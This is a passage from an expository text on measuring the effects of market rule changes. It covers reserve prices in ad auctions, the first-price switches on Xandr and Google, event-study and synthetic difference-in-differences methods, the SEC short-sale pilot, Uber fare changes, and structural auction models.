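The larger gain with few advertisers fits the theory. In one of the paper's calculations, where each position on the page gets 70% as many clicks as the one above, introducing the best reserve raises revenue by 375% with two bidders but 45% with six. The loss on keywords with low optimal reserves was unintended. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that the quality adjustment may have left some high-quality ads with a reserve below the old 10 cents.

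They also suspect that advertisers spend little time on their bids for rarely searched keywords, which would make the theory a poor guide there. The loss on those keywords may also be due to poorer estimates of values. They ignored the possibility that advertisers would bid less once they realised that Yahoo used their bids to set future reserves, arguing that this matters little when there are many bidders.

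How bidders respond matters because a reserve directly changes only what the lowest advertiser pays. Suppose three advertisers bid 50, 30 and 16 cents, and the reserve rises from 10 to 15 cents. The third now pays 15 cents, but the others still pay 30 and 16. They will pay more only if the advertisers below them raise their bids. Those advertisers have reason to do so because a lower position is no longer as cheap. Edelman and Schwarz (2010), in *Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions*, show that most of the extra revenue from an optimal reserve comes from advertisers above the lowest one, so a test that ended before bids changed would miss most of the gain.

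Yahoo's measurement in August came late enough for many advertisers to have adjusted. But two 30-day averages can't show whether revenue was still rising, or whether advertisers later cut their budgets. The small control group is another weakness, since there were about 19 treated keywords for every control keyword and advertisers could buy both. If keywords in the two groups earned similar amounts, a shift of just 0.1% of treated spending to control keywords would raise control revenue by 1.9% and lower the estimate by about two percentage points. The estimated gain of 2.7% could therefore be well below the true effect on the treated keywords. In the later version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) again conclude that revenue increased substantially.

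*Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets* (Choi and Mela, 2018) also found, in experiments on display ads, that advertisers increased their bids when the reserve rose, which is consistent with campaigns that must reach a minimum number of impressions. It found that reserves raised a publisher's revenue by 32%. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports a 35% gain over having no reserve.

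### Tracing the effect over time

An event study estimates a separate effect for each day or week, so it can show whether an effect is still changing. Leaving out seasonal terms, Goke and colleagues fitted

y_pt = α_p + γ_t + Σ_k β_k D_pk(t) + ε_pt.

Here y_pt is the average price at publisher p on day t, α_p is that publisher's usual price level, and γ_t captures anything that moves all publishers' prices on day t. D_pk(t) equals 1 if p is a treated publisher and day t is k days after the switch, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_k is the effect k days after the switch, and ε_pt is random error. Setting β₋₁ to zero makes every estimate relative to the day before the switch. The seasonal terms let each publisher have its own pattern by day of the week, day of the month, month and end of quarter.

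The coefficients for days before the switch provide a check on the parallel trends assumption, since the rule can't have had an effect yet. If they drift up or down, the trends were probably not parallel. Researchers often treat confidence intervals that include zero on those days as support for the assumption, but *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) points out that this is statistically invalid. An early difference of 2%, give or take 15 percentage points, is compatible with either no drift or a large one, so noisy data pass the check easily. The paper proposes equivalence testing instead, which requires researchers to show that the early differences are smaller than a stated limit.

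Goke and colleagues analysed each switch on Xandr separately. Pooling several switches in one regression can make earlier adopters serve as controls for later ones. If an early adopter's price were falling because bidders had learned to shade their bids, the regression could subtract that decline as if it were market-wide and overstate the effect of the later switch.

### Reweighting the control group

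When no control group has followed the same trend as the treated publishers, it may be possible to build one. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences*, gives more weight to controls whose past resembles that of the treatment group and to earlier periods that resemble the later one. The estimate is

(T₁ − Σ_s λ_s T_s) − Σ_p ω_p (C_p1 − Σ_s λ_s C_ps),

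where T_s and C_ps are the outcomes of the treatment group and of control publisher p in earlier period s. The weights ω_p on publishers and λ_s on periods each add up to 1. With equal weights, this is ordinary difference-in-differences.

For example, suppose a treated publisher's price has been rising by 15 cents a week, while one control publisher's price has been rising by 20 cents a week and another's has been flat. A weighted average of the controls, with three quarters of the weight on the rising one and one quarter on the flat one, also rises by 15 cents a week. If the treated price rises by 45 cents in the week after the switch while the controls continue as before, the estimated effect is 30 cents. A simple average of the two controls would have given 35 cents.

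The weights can only match trends from before the switch. They don't help if something new happens afterwards to only one group, or if the treatment affects the controls.

### Four switches on Xandr

The other three switches on Xandr involved European media companies that Goke and colleagues do not name. The table shows the estimated jump in the average price as a percentage of its level before the switch. The event-study figures are for the day after the switch, and the synthetic figures are for the following week.

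| Switch | Treatment group | Control group | Event study | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 publishers of the global company | 38 of its other publishers | +73% | +43% |
| September 2019 | 44 publishers of Company A in Country X | 32 European publishers | +34% | +25% |
| April 2020 | 15 publishers of Company B in Country Y | 48 European publishers | +41% | +25% |
| June 2020 | 1 publisher of Company A in Country Y | 48 European publishers | +63% | no clear change |

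The two columns are not directly comparable. The synthetic estimates use weekly data and percentage changes, and weight small and large publishers equally. Goke and colleagues also describe counting the week of the switch as part of the earlier period, which would put some first-price days in the baseline and make the effect look smaller. Estimates from daily data were similar, though, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

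After the 2017 switch, the price stayed higher for the full 60 days in the event study. After the 2019 switch, the increase shrank and was statistically insignificant by about day 60. After the two switches in 2020, the increase became insignificant by about day 30.

Goke and colleagues interpret the temporary price increases as slow learning, because if bidders had known at once how much to shade their bids, the price should have moved straight to its new level and stayed there. Lack of notice is an unlikely explanation, since publishers told the bidding firms about the change and every bid request stated the auction type.

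A comparison between bidders supports this reading. Some advertisers used Xandr's own bidding software, which was probably better prepared because Xandr had coordinated the switch. In 2017, the price these advertisers paid rose by 39% at first, and the increase was insignificant after six days. The price other bidders paid rose by 84% and stayed high for 60 days. The initial increases were also smaller for users of Xandr's software in September 2019 (27% against 42%) and June 2020 (37% against 67%).

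April 2020 was the exception, with increases of 68% for Xandr's users and 41% for the rest. Xandr's users bought only 3.5% of Company B's impressions before the switch and cut their purchases by 80% afterwards. They may have shaded so much that they won only the most valuable impressions. A bidder's size did not reliably predict its response. In 2017 the price rose most for small bidders and least for medium-sized ones.

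### How strong the evidence for slow learning is

The synthetic estimates make it less certain that the effect faded. For the 2019 switch, the price returned to its earlier level after about 10 weeks when measured in percentages, but not quite when measured in dollars, and in some versions it later rose again. Company B's price approached its earlier level, rose again, and returned only around week 15. For the single publisher that switched in June 2020, the estimated increase peaked at 68% in week 8, but the confidence interval included zero throughout.

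That publisher provides very little evidence in either direction. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) explains that one treated cluster yields only one estimate, so it is hard to tell how much the result would vary by chance. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, warn that standard methods may be unreliable with few treated units even when the total sample is large. The other switches have a milder version of this problem. The 44 publishers in Country X belong to one company and switched on the same day, so a shock to that country's ad market could affect them all.

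Goke and colleagues acknowledge some differences in trend before the switches, but these were much smaller than the estimated jumps. The differences were larger when they measured prices in percentages, which is one reason they added the synthetic method. They also estimated effects as if each switch had happened a year earlier. Three of the four false switches showed no significant effect, and the fourth, for the single publisher, showed a negative one. This suggests that a regular seasonal pattern did not produce the jumps.

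The comparison can't rule out the effects of events specific to 2020. Company B switched on April 1, a few weeks after the coronavirus pandemic began to disrupt life in Europe. Goke and colleagues saw no obvious effect of the pandemic on prices, but the control group's average price was 20% lower in April than in March. Most of the control publishers' sales came from outside Country Y, which makes bidders less likely to move money between the two groups but also makes it less likely that the pandemic affected both groups equally.

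The 2019 switch is hard to interpret for a different reason: Google's exchange moved to first price in the same month, according to *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (2020). Bidders may have improved their shading mainly because of Google's much larger market, in which case they might have taken longer to adapt if Company A had switched alone.

The average price of a sold impression can also rise while revenue falls. If a publisher sells one impression for $2 and another for $6, the average price is $4. If shading pushes the lower bid below the reserve, only the $6 impression sells, so the average price rises by 50% and revenue falls by 25%, although nobody has overpaid. Something like this may have happened in Country X. In the first 30 days, the treated publishers' average price rose by 21%, but they sold 43% fewer impressions and earned 31% less, while revenue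 at the control publishers rose by 29%. The synthetic estimates also show that sales and revenue fell in Country X.

Budgets could have a similar effect. If advertisers spent a fixed amount at the treated publishers and bought fewer impressions, the price per impression would rise. Goke and colleagues argue against this as the main explanation because sales did not clearly fall, except in Country X, and most campaigns spread their money widely. Of the revenue that the 2017 treatment group earned from campaigns using Xandr's software, 68% came from campaigns that spent less than three quarters of their money with that group.

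The 2017 switch gives the best evidence that bidders shaded too little at first, because it involved the most publishers and the number of impressions sold barely changed. But the initial gain faded least after this switch, perhaps because 60 days was too short for bidders with little experience of first-price auctions to adapt. The gain faded more clearly after the 2019 switch, but the drop in sales makes those prices hard to interpret. Learning is still the most plausible explanation for the overall pattern, especially given the difference between users of Xandr's software and other bidders. Alcobendas and Zeithammer also found bid-level evidence of insufficient shading after another exchange's switch. The data do not show how much of the initial gain lasts.

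### Google's 2019 test

Google's test showed no comparable jump. Google announced in March 2019 that it would move Ad Manager, its system for selling publishers' ad space, to first-price auctions. It tested the change on 1% of traffic in June and 10% in August, according to AdExchanger's *Google's First-Price Auction Switch Is Making Header Bidding Partners Win More*. Google reported that the effect on publishers' total revenue was "neutral to positive" on average and that buyers outside Google won a larger share of impressions.

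The contrast with Xandr arises partly because Google measured publishers' revenue from all their advertising sources, so money that moved to its exchange from another one would not count as a gain. The test also changed more than the payment rule, because Google gave up its ability to bid after seeing everyone else's bids.

Bidders were also better prepared by 2019. *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* argues that the response to one exchange's switch depends heavily on which rules the other exchanges use. Many exchanges had already moved to first price, so bidders had reason to develop shading software before Google's test began. The same switch could therefore have produced a large initial gain in 2017 and almost none in 2019.

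Google expected the long-run effect to be neutral to positive too, but AdExchanger noted that it could change as buyers adjusted their shading and publishers adjusted their reserves. AdExchanger also reported that most shading software saved buyers about 20%, which could cost publishers as much. Bichler and colleagues mention that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching. Google planned to move all its partners to first price within a few weeks of announcing the results, which would leave no second-price auctions in Ad Manager as a control group.

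## Difference-in-differences when the control group also reacts

Difference-in-differences needs a control group that doesn't react to the treatment. One way to check whether the control group reacts is to find a market that adopted a new rule in two steps, first for some participants and later for everyone. The US stock market dropped a restriction on short selling this way between 2005 and 2007. The control stocks seem to have reacted at both steps, in opposite directions.

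### The short-sale pilot

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. The uptick rule, which dated from the 1930s, was meant to limit short selling in falling markets. It required a short sale on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to take place above the price of the last trade, or at that price if the latest price change had been upwards. If a stock had just fallen from $20.01 to $20.00, a short seller couldn't sell at once to someone bidding $20.00 and had to wait for a buyer willing to pay at least $20.01.

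In May 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a pilot that suspended the rule for every third stock in the Russell 3000 index, ranked by trading volume. On July 6, 2007, it repealed the rule for all stocks. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential pilot problems*, examined short-sale orders on the NYSE for 20 trading days before and after each change. Their 2007 sample had 360 pilot stocks and 728 non-pilot stocks.

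They measured how aggressively short sellers traded by comparing sale prices with the midpoint between the bid (the highest price a buyer is offering) and the ask (the lowest price a seller will accept). A short seller who waits for a buyer usually sells above the midpoint, and one who takes the existing bid sells below it. The measure is the midpoint minus the sale price, as a share of the midpoint, averaged over the day's short sales with more weight on larger ones, so it rises as short sellers become more aggressive. Selling at $20.01 when the midpoint is $20.00 counts as −5 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

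### Direct and indirect effects

Let Y(T, ψ) be the average outcome for a stock when a share ψ of all stocks is exempt from the uptick rule, with T = 1 if the stock itself is exempt and T = 0 if it isn't. If the exempt share rises from φ to ψ, the total effect on a newly exempt stock is

Y(1, ψ) − Y(0, φ) = [Y(1, ψ) − Y(0, ψ)] + [Y(0, ψ) − Y(0, φ)].

The first bracket is the direct effect of a stock's own exemption. The second is the indirect effect of exempting other stocks while the stock's own rule stays the same. Difference-in-differences estimates only the direct effect, which equals the total effect if the control group doesn't react.

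Boehmer and colleagues estimated both parts with the regression

Y_it = β₀ + β₁A_t + β₂T_i + β₃A_tT_i + ε_it,

where A_t is 1 after the rule change and T_i is 1 for pilot stocks. In 2005 the direct effect is β₃ and the indirect effect is β₁, the change in the stocks that were still under the rule. In 2007 the pilot stocks became the control group, because they were already exempt. The direct effect is then −β₃, the indirect effect is β₁ + β₃, and the total is β₁. The table shows the results in basis points.

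| Stocks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: newly exempt | −4.1 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| 2005: control, still under the rule | −4.3 | −5.9 | −1.6 |
| 2007: newly exempt | −5.9 | −2.1 | +3.8 |
| 2007: control, exempt since 2005 | −3.1 | −2.0 | +1.1 |

Jones (2019) notes in slides on the research that "Controls aren't actually controls." In 2005, the control stocks moved 1.6 basis points in the opposite direction from the newly exempt stocks, so difference-in-differences gives 1.9 + 1.6 = 3.5 basis points, about 80% more than the actual change in the newly exempt stocks. In 2007, the controls moved 1.1 basis points in the same direction as the newly exempt stocks, so the estimate is 3.8 − 1.1 = 2.7 basis points, 29% less than the actual change.

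The errors were worse for another measure, the share of short-sale orders priced to trade immediately. In 2005 the share fell by 1.0 percentage point in the newly exempt stocks, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and by 2.8 points in the control stocks, so difference-in-differences showed an increase of 1.8 points. In 2007 the share rose by 4.4 points in the newly exempt stocks and 4.0 points in the controls, so difference-in-differences showed almost no effect.

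These totals describe a move from exempting no stocks to exempting a third, and then from a third to all. A regulator deciding on full repeal needs the effect of going from none to all, which is roughly the sum of the two steps. For the first measure, the sum is 1.9 + 1.1 = 3.0 basis points for the pilot stocks and −1.6 + 3.8 = 2.2 for the others, or about 2.5 on average. The 2005 comparison therefore overstated the effect of full repeal by roughly 40%. The SEC chose the pilot stocks almost at random and every stock ended up under the same rule, so the two sums should be equal, and the gap of 0.8 gives some idea of the error. The calculation also leaves out any adjustment between the summer of 2005 and the summer of 2007.

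### Why the control stocks reacted

Boehmer and colleagues think that in 2005 aggressive short sellers moved to the pilot stocks, which had become easier to short. The short sellers who kept trading the control stocks would then have been more patient on average.

They propose a different cause for 2007. Some strategies require selling a whole list of stocks at once. In index arbitrage, for example, a trader buys stock-index futures when they are cheap compared with the shares in the index, and shorts all the shares at the same time. While the uptick rule still covered two thirds of stocks, the trader might have failed to sell some of the shares in time. Full repeal removed that risk, so traders could sell aggressively across the list, including in stocks that had been exempt for two years. Registered broker-dealers already had an exemption for index arbitrage, so any increase in that strategy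 must have come from other traders.

To test these explanations, the researchers measured how closely short selling in the two groups moved together over 15-minute intervals. When short selling in pilot stocks rose by one percentage point of trading volume, it rose in the other stocks by 0.98 points before the 2005 suspension and 0.90 after it. The figure was 0.79 before the 2007 repeal and 0.96 after it. This pattern fits both explanations but doesn't prove either, because a rule that restrains short selling in only one group would weaken the link between the groups even if no trader switched stocks. A comparison based on membership in the S&P 500, an index that many investors track, gives some further support to the explanation for 2007. Among already exempt stocks, the share of orders priced to trade immediately rose by 6 points for index members and 3 points for other stocks.

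The evidence for the indirect effects is weaker than for the direct ones. An indirect effect is measured only as a before-and-after change in the control stocks, so a change in market conditions could produce it. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that it has no plausible control group, because the pilot and the repeal affected every stock traded in the US. Conditions did change in July 2007, when the typical pilot stock's prices became much more volatile within the day.

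Adjusting for volatility, trading costs and price efficiency on the previous day reduced the 2007 indirect effect from 1.1 to 0.8 basis points and changed the 2005 effect from −1.6 to −1.8. But the same adjustment reduced the 2007 indirect effect on all investors' trading costs from 0.83 basis points to about zero. It is hard to know which figure to believe, because if the repeal itself raised trading costs across the market, adjusting for the previous day's costs would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

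### Uber's fares

Interference within a market causes less trouble when researchers compare whole markets, because each market's outcome already includes the effects that its participants have on one another. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, used this approach to study Uber's fares in 36 US cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its fares several times in every city, often on different dates and by different amounts. To trace the effects over time, the researchers fitted

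y_it = α_i + Σ_τ β_τ log b_i,t−τ + g_i t + d_t + ε_it.

Here y_it is the log of an outcome, such as drivers' average hourly earnings, in city i and week t. The fare b is the price of a typical trip without surge pricing, the surcharge that Uber adds when demand is high. The city terms α_i and week terms d_t correspond to the publisher and day terms in the Xandr event study, and g_i t is a separate trend for each city. Adding up the coefficients β_τ gives the effect of a fare change a given number of weeks later.

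After a 10% fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week, but by the eighth week they were only about 1% above their old level. The estimated gain from a model with a single long-run effect was 0.7%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Drivers responded to the higher earnings by working more hours, while passengers travelled less. The share of working time that drivers spent with a passenger fell by about 7%, and average surge pricing fell by about 2%. Multiplying the changes in the fare, surge pricing and time with passengers gives 1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 1.00, so hourly earnings ended up at roughly their old level.

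A test that randomised drivers would have missed this adjustment. Suppose Uber paid a random half of a city's drivers 10% more per trip and left passengers' fares alone. The treated drivers would work longer hours, and all drivers would spend more time waiting because they compete for the same passengers. If time with passengers fell by 7% for everyone, treated drivers would earn about 2% more per hour than before and control drivers 7% less. The treated drivers would still earn 10% more than the controls, as on the first day, so a longer test would not reveal the problem. Drivers in Boston don't compete for passengers in Seattle, so comparing cities captures the extra waiting.

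Using cities leaves few units to compare, and Uber did not choose them at random. It seems to have cut fares more where drivers spent less time with passengers. Hall and colleagues found no sign that earnings were already rising or falling before the fare changes, and fare cuts and increases had effects of similar size in opposite directions. These checks make the main result credible, though two of the three researchers worked at Uber. The effect on earnings after the eighth week is less clear. Near the end of the model's 25 weeks, the estimated effect was negative, but the confidence interval again included zero.

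When there are many separate markets, researchers can also vary the treated share across them and estimate direct and indirect effects together. Huber (2022), in *Estimating General Equilibrium Spillovers of Large-Scale Shocks*, estimates both by regressing a firm's outcome on its own treatment and on the average treatment of the other firms in its group. When a large German bank cut its lending, each job lost at a firm that borrowed from it led to the loss of 1.6 more at other firms in the region. Lending $100,000 to a typical affected firm would add 1.2 jobs in the region through the direct effect alone, and 2.8 with the indirect effect included.

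Huber warns that estimates of how firms affect each other can have the wrong sign if researchers overlook one of the ways they do so, even when treatment is random. In German data, firms selling similar products seemed to affect each other strongly until Huber accounted for effects between firms in the same region.

A national stock market can't be divided into cities, and neither can an ad exchange where one campaign buys impressions in many countries. The budget-split experiment avoids this problem by turning one market into two, but a stock market regulator can't easily give every trader two separate budgets. General-equilibrium methods instead estimate the indirect effect from how participants respond to prices.

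### The debate over regulatory pilots

Economists disagree about how much regulators should rely on pilots. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019) recommends them only when a rule's effects are very uncertain, a pilot could reduce that uncertainty at reasonable cost, and the results would persuade people. *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* (Harris, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case.

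Pilots are attractive mainly because they can be randomised tests in which real traders risk their own money. They can also win over sceptics. According to the Roundtable, the short-sale pilot mostly confirmed what economists expected, but its results eased public fears about short selling and helped the SEC repeal the uptick rule.

Besides the reactions of control stocks, the Roundtable points to two problems with measuring long-run effects. Traders know which rule each stock is under, so those with a stake in the regulator's decision can change their behaviour to influence it. Google avoided this by not telling advertisers about its tests, but a regulator has to publish its rules. Firms may also choose not to adapt to a temporary rule if adapting is expensive. In a later pilot, the SEC raised the minimum price step for some stocks from one cent to five for two years, partly in the hope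 that more financial analysts would cover them. Coverage didn't increase, and investors' trading costs rose substantially. The Roundtable thinks theory gave little reason to expect more coverage, but notes that analysts may have needed more than two years to respond, and that hiring them is risky if the rule may not last.

Pilots are also expensive, and opponents of a rule can use them to delay it. The Roundtable argues that existing data are often cheaper and just as informative. A five-cent step on a $50 stock is economically similar to a one-cent step on a $10 stock, so researchers could have compared stocks that already traded at those prices. Harris used this method in 1994 to predict the effects of smaller steps, and the Roundtable, for which Harris was a contact, reports that the predictions were close to the later results. Such data can show settled behaviour because traders have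 traded with the existing steps for years. But the method works only if something close to the new rule already exists, and a $10 stock may differ from a $50 one in other ways.

Boehmer and colleagues still consider randomised pilots the cleanest way to evaluate a rule change, but advise regulators to work out beforehand how the control group might react. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, found no principled reason to rank experiments below conventional cost-benefit analysis. They add that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too reluctant to let them.

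The Roundtable also wants regulators to say in advance how they will analyse a pilot, so that nobody can pick the most convenient results afterwards. Later research on the short-sale pilot shows why this matters. Many studies credited the pilot with effects far removed from trading. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (2024) re-examined four of them, using a single method and a sample close to the original experiment, and found little support for the reported effects.

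## Structural auction models that assume equilibrium

A platform that can't find an unaffected control group can instead predict the effect of a new rule from bids made under the old one. Economists do this with a structural auction model, in three steps:

1. They infer what an impression is worth to each bidder from its bids, assuming that every bidder is already bidding as well as it can against its rivals.
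2. They hold these values fixed when the rule changes.
3. They compute the bids that would form an equilibrium among the same bidders under the new rule, and the revenue those bids would bring.

The third step directly predicts settled behaviour in a fully treated market, so the method doesn't require a treatment group or a long wait. Yahoo set its 2008 reserve prices using a model of this type. But if the first step gives the wrong values, the error carries through the next two steps into the prediction.

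### From bids to values

In a second-price auction for a single impression, a profit-maximising bidder bids its value, so the analyst can read the value directly from the bid. In a first-price auction, the bidder shades its bid below its value, and the analyst has to work out by how much.

Let G(b) be the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, and g(b) the density of that bid. A bidder with value v that bids b expects to earn (v − b)G(b). If it raises its bid slightly, it gains (v − b)g(b) from extra wins but loses G(b), because it pays more in the auctions it would have won anyway. At the best bid, the gain equals the loss, so

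v = b + G(b)/g(b).

The last term is the amount of shading. An analyst with records of all the bids can estimate G and g and then calculate the value behind each bid. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong published this method in 2000, and the textbook chapter *Estimating Auction Models* applies it to timber auctions.

The formula recovers the correct values in the earlier two-bidder market once both bidders have settled on bidding half their values. A rival's bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives v = b + 2b/2 = 2b.

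Values may change with the rule, though. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, give the example of an advertiser that wants only one impression and can wait for another chance to buy it. It bids as if the impression were worth v − V, where v is the impression's value to the advertiser and V is the profit it expects from waiting. If v is $3 and V is $1, it bids $2 in a second-price auction. If a new reserve price reduced V to $0.50, it would bid $2.50. An analyst who treated $2 as a fixed value would underestimate the bids under the new rule.

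The third step can also be difficult because some markets, such as second-price auctions with return targets, have several equilibria. The analyst then has to decide which one the market would reach.

### When bidders have not adapted

Suppose the two-bidder market has just switched from second price to first price, and both bidders still bid their full values. Rival bids are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G(b) = b and g(b) = 1. The formula again gives 2b, but each bid is now the bidder's full value, so the inferred values are twice the true ones.

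The analyst then uses these values to choose a reserve price. The formula Yahoo used gives a reserve of 1 for inferred values between 0 and 2, but the correct reserve is 1/2. No bidder's true value is above 1, so nothing sells once bidders stop paying more than impressions are worth.

The model would fit the data perfectly. If values were between 0 and 2, bidders in equilibrium would make the bids that the analyst observed, and revenue would average 2/3, as it does just after the switch. The model predicts that a reserve of 1 would increase revenue to 5/6, but long-run revenue would actually fall from 1/3 to zero.

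A smaller error does much less damage. The table shows the results if both bidders bid a different share of their values when the analyst collects the data. Without a reserve, long-run revenue is 0.333.

| Bid as a share of value | Inferred values | Recommended reserve | Long-run revenue with that reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | correct | 0.50 | 0.417 |
| 65% | 30% too high | 0.65 | 0.390 |
| 75% | 50% too high | 0.75 | 0.333 |
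| 100% | 100% too high | 1.00 | 0 |

When inferred values are 30% too high, the platform still gets about two thirds of the possible gain. At 50%, the gain disappears.

### Bids that stayed too high

An analyst who also had bids from before the switch could detect this mistake, because second-price bids reveal values directly. Alcobendas and Zeithammer had such data. They studied an unnamed ad platform that moved all its auctions from second price to first price in early 2019, after announcing the date. Their sample contained 19 million bids for one ad position on one website, from one month before the switch to three months after it. Four large bidding firms placed the bids for 11 creatives (individual ads) that ran throughout the period.

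The standard formula assumes that a bidder could not gain by bidding either more or less. Alcobendas and Zeithammer assumed only that it preferred its bid to any lower one. If s is the size of a possible cut in the bid, this means

G(b)(v − b) > G(b − s)(v − b + s).

Rearranging gives a lower bound on the value:

v > b + s × G(b − s) / (G(b) − G(b − s)).

Each possible cut gives a bound, and the researchers used the highest. As s shrinks towards zero, the bound approaches the standard formula, b + G(b)/g(b).

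For example, suppose an advertiser bids $1.00 and wins 20% of the time, and a bid of $0.80 would win 15% of the time. The bound is 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.15/0.05 = $1.60. If the advertiser bid only $1.20 for the same impression before the switch, it hasn't shaded enough. With a value of $1.20, it earns an average of 4 cents per auction by bidding $1.00 and would earn 6 cents by bidding $0.80.

This calculation requires a good estimate of how often a lower bid would win. Rivals tend to bid more for a user whom one advertiser finds attractive, so an advertiser's low bids usually face weaker competition than its high bids. The win rate of its actual low bids therefore overstates how often it would win if it lowered a high bid. To avoid this error, Alcobendas and Zeithammer estimated G from auctions where the same firm had bid a similar amount for the same creative within a few hours. A typical estimate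 used more than 1,000 such auctions.

Bids fell by only about 5% on average after the switch, while the cost of an impression rose by about 35% and stayed high for all three months. The firms bid as if impressions had become at least 30% more valuable. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found too little shading for 8 of the 11 creatives, and the average bound showed no downward trend. Some firms shaded enough on one creative and too little on another, so differences in skill between firms do not fully explain the result.

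Yet about five weeks after the switch, the website's overall revenue and prices returned to normal relative to foreign websites that had not yet switched. An analyst who waited for average prices to settle before applying the standard formula would still have overestimated these advertisers' values. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that firms may have adapted only on new creatives, or that other bidders shaded too much or left. This also makes the fading price increases on Xandr weaker evidence that bidders had learned to shade.

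The result may not apply to most ads, which run for less time than these did. It also depends on how the researchers measured values before the switch. They normally used the average bid in the previous month. When they instead used the highest weekly average from that month, the bounds for seven creatives still exceeded that figure by at least 10% in all or most weeks of the three months.

A more basic objection is that the test assumes bidders maximise profit. Software that maximises value subject to a return target has less reason to shade its bids in a first-price auction, so it could appear to bid too much even after adapting fully. But if the target was already binding, the cost of an impression could not have risen by a third unless impressions had become more valuable or the advertiser had relaxed the target. A fixed, binding budget is also unlikely, because advertisers would have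 had to buy fewer impressions at the higher prices, but the average creative won about twice as many in the month after the switch.

Bidding firms had little experience with first-price auctions in early 2019. Alcobendas and Zeithammer cite anecdotal evidence suggesting that most of the firms in the study ignored the reserve price when choosing their bids, and say that all such firms now use it. The equilibrium assumption may therefore be more reasonable for recent data, but their results suggest testing it before relying on the inferred values.

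### Timber sold under two rules

Data from two auction formats provide one such test, because the same values should explain behaviour in both. In the two-bidder example, an analyst who inferred values between 0 and 2 would predict average second-price revenue of 2/3. The actual average is 1/3, so the mistake would be obvious.

*Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano, 2011) made this kind of comparison with US Forest Service timber auctions. In the sealed auctions, each firm submitted one bid, and the highest bidder paid its bid. In the open auctions, firms could see and respond to one another's bids, so the price stopped rising once the second-strongest bidder dropped out.

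The sealed auctions attracted more small bidders, who won a larger share of the timber. In some cases, the sealed auctions also raised more revenue. One explanation from auction theory is that a large firm with a high value can always outbid a small rival in an open auction, but has to guess how much to bid in a sealed one. If it bids too far below its value, the small firm can win. Small firms therefore have more reason to pay the cost of preparing a bid for a sealed auction.

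Athey and colleagues built a model in which firms decide whether to take part. They estimated bidders' values from the sealed bids and then compared the model's predictions with the outcomes of the open auctions. The model could explain both the direction and the size of the differences between formats. A model that kept the same bidders in both formats would have missed part of the effect, because the format changed who took part.

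This is good evidence that an equilibrium model can predict the effect of one rule from data gathered under another. But both formats were established ways of selling timber, and the bidders were firms deciding how much to offer for large tracts. The study doesn't show how long bidders would take to adapt to an unfamiliar rule, or whether the method works when software places bids under a budget or return target.

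### Bids that reflect constraints

In a second-price auction, the analyst can infer values without assuming that the market is in equilibrium, because truthful bidding is optimal whatever rivals do. But an autobidder's bid depends on its constraint as well as the impression's value, and the two earlier numerical examples show how misleading it can be to treat the bid as the value.

In the budget example, the software bid about $2 for an impression worth $2.90. An analyst who treated the bid as the value would predict that a reserve of $2.50 would drive the advertiser away, but the advertiser kept spending its full budget.

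In the return-target example, each impression was worth $10 to the advertiser. Suppose it bid $15. An analyst who treated that bid as the advertiser's value would predict that a $7 reserve on the cheaper type would increase its spending from $19 to $21 per pair of impressions, but its spending actually settled at $17.50.

The model can include the constraints, but the analyst first has to find out which ones advertisers face. Choi and Mela's field experiment, which raised a publisher's revenue by about a third, was also used to identify them. The publisher was one of the ten largest in the US and previously had no reserve prices. In each of 12 tests, the researchers paired two similar groups of ad slots and randomly chose one to receive a reserve price. They compared bids and payments in the 11 weeks before the change with those in the roughly six and a half weeks after it.

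Bids in the treatment group rose by 6 cents per thousand impressions relative to the control group, although a reserve should not change the bids of advertisers who bid their values. Total payments also rose, while the number of impressions won did not clearly change. A budget that was already binding would have kept total payments the same, and one that became binding because of the reserve would have reduced bids. Choi and Mela concluded that some advertisers had to win a minimum number of impressions, which fits the common industry practice of tracking the share of auctions an advertiser wins.

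In their model, an advertiser maximises value minus payments, subject to winning at least that minimum. Its best bid is

b = v + μ,

where μ is the extra amount it will pay for an impression that helps it reach the minimum. If truthful bids already win enough impressions, μ is zero. Otherwise, μ is just large enough for the advertiser to reach the minimum on average.

A reserve price can increase μ. Suppose impressions worth $1 and $3 to an advertiser arrive in equal numbers, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $4. The advertiser needs to win at least 40% of all impressions. Without a reserve, truthful bids win a quarter of the $1 impressions and three quarters of the $3 ones, or 50% overall, so μ is zero. With a reserve of $2, the advertiser no longer wins any $1 impressions, and its overall share falls to 37.5%. It has to add 20 cents to its bids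 to reach 40%, because a bid of $3.20 wins 80% of the $3 impressions.

A model that treated bids as values would miss this response. In the 2018 draft, Choi and Mela estimated that without a reserve, the minimum led 19% of advertisers to raise their bids by about 20%. With higher reserves, these figures rose to 32% and 25%. They also found that ignoring the minimum would lead the publisher to set its reserves 27% too low.

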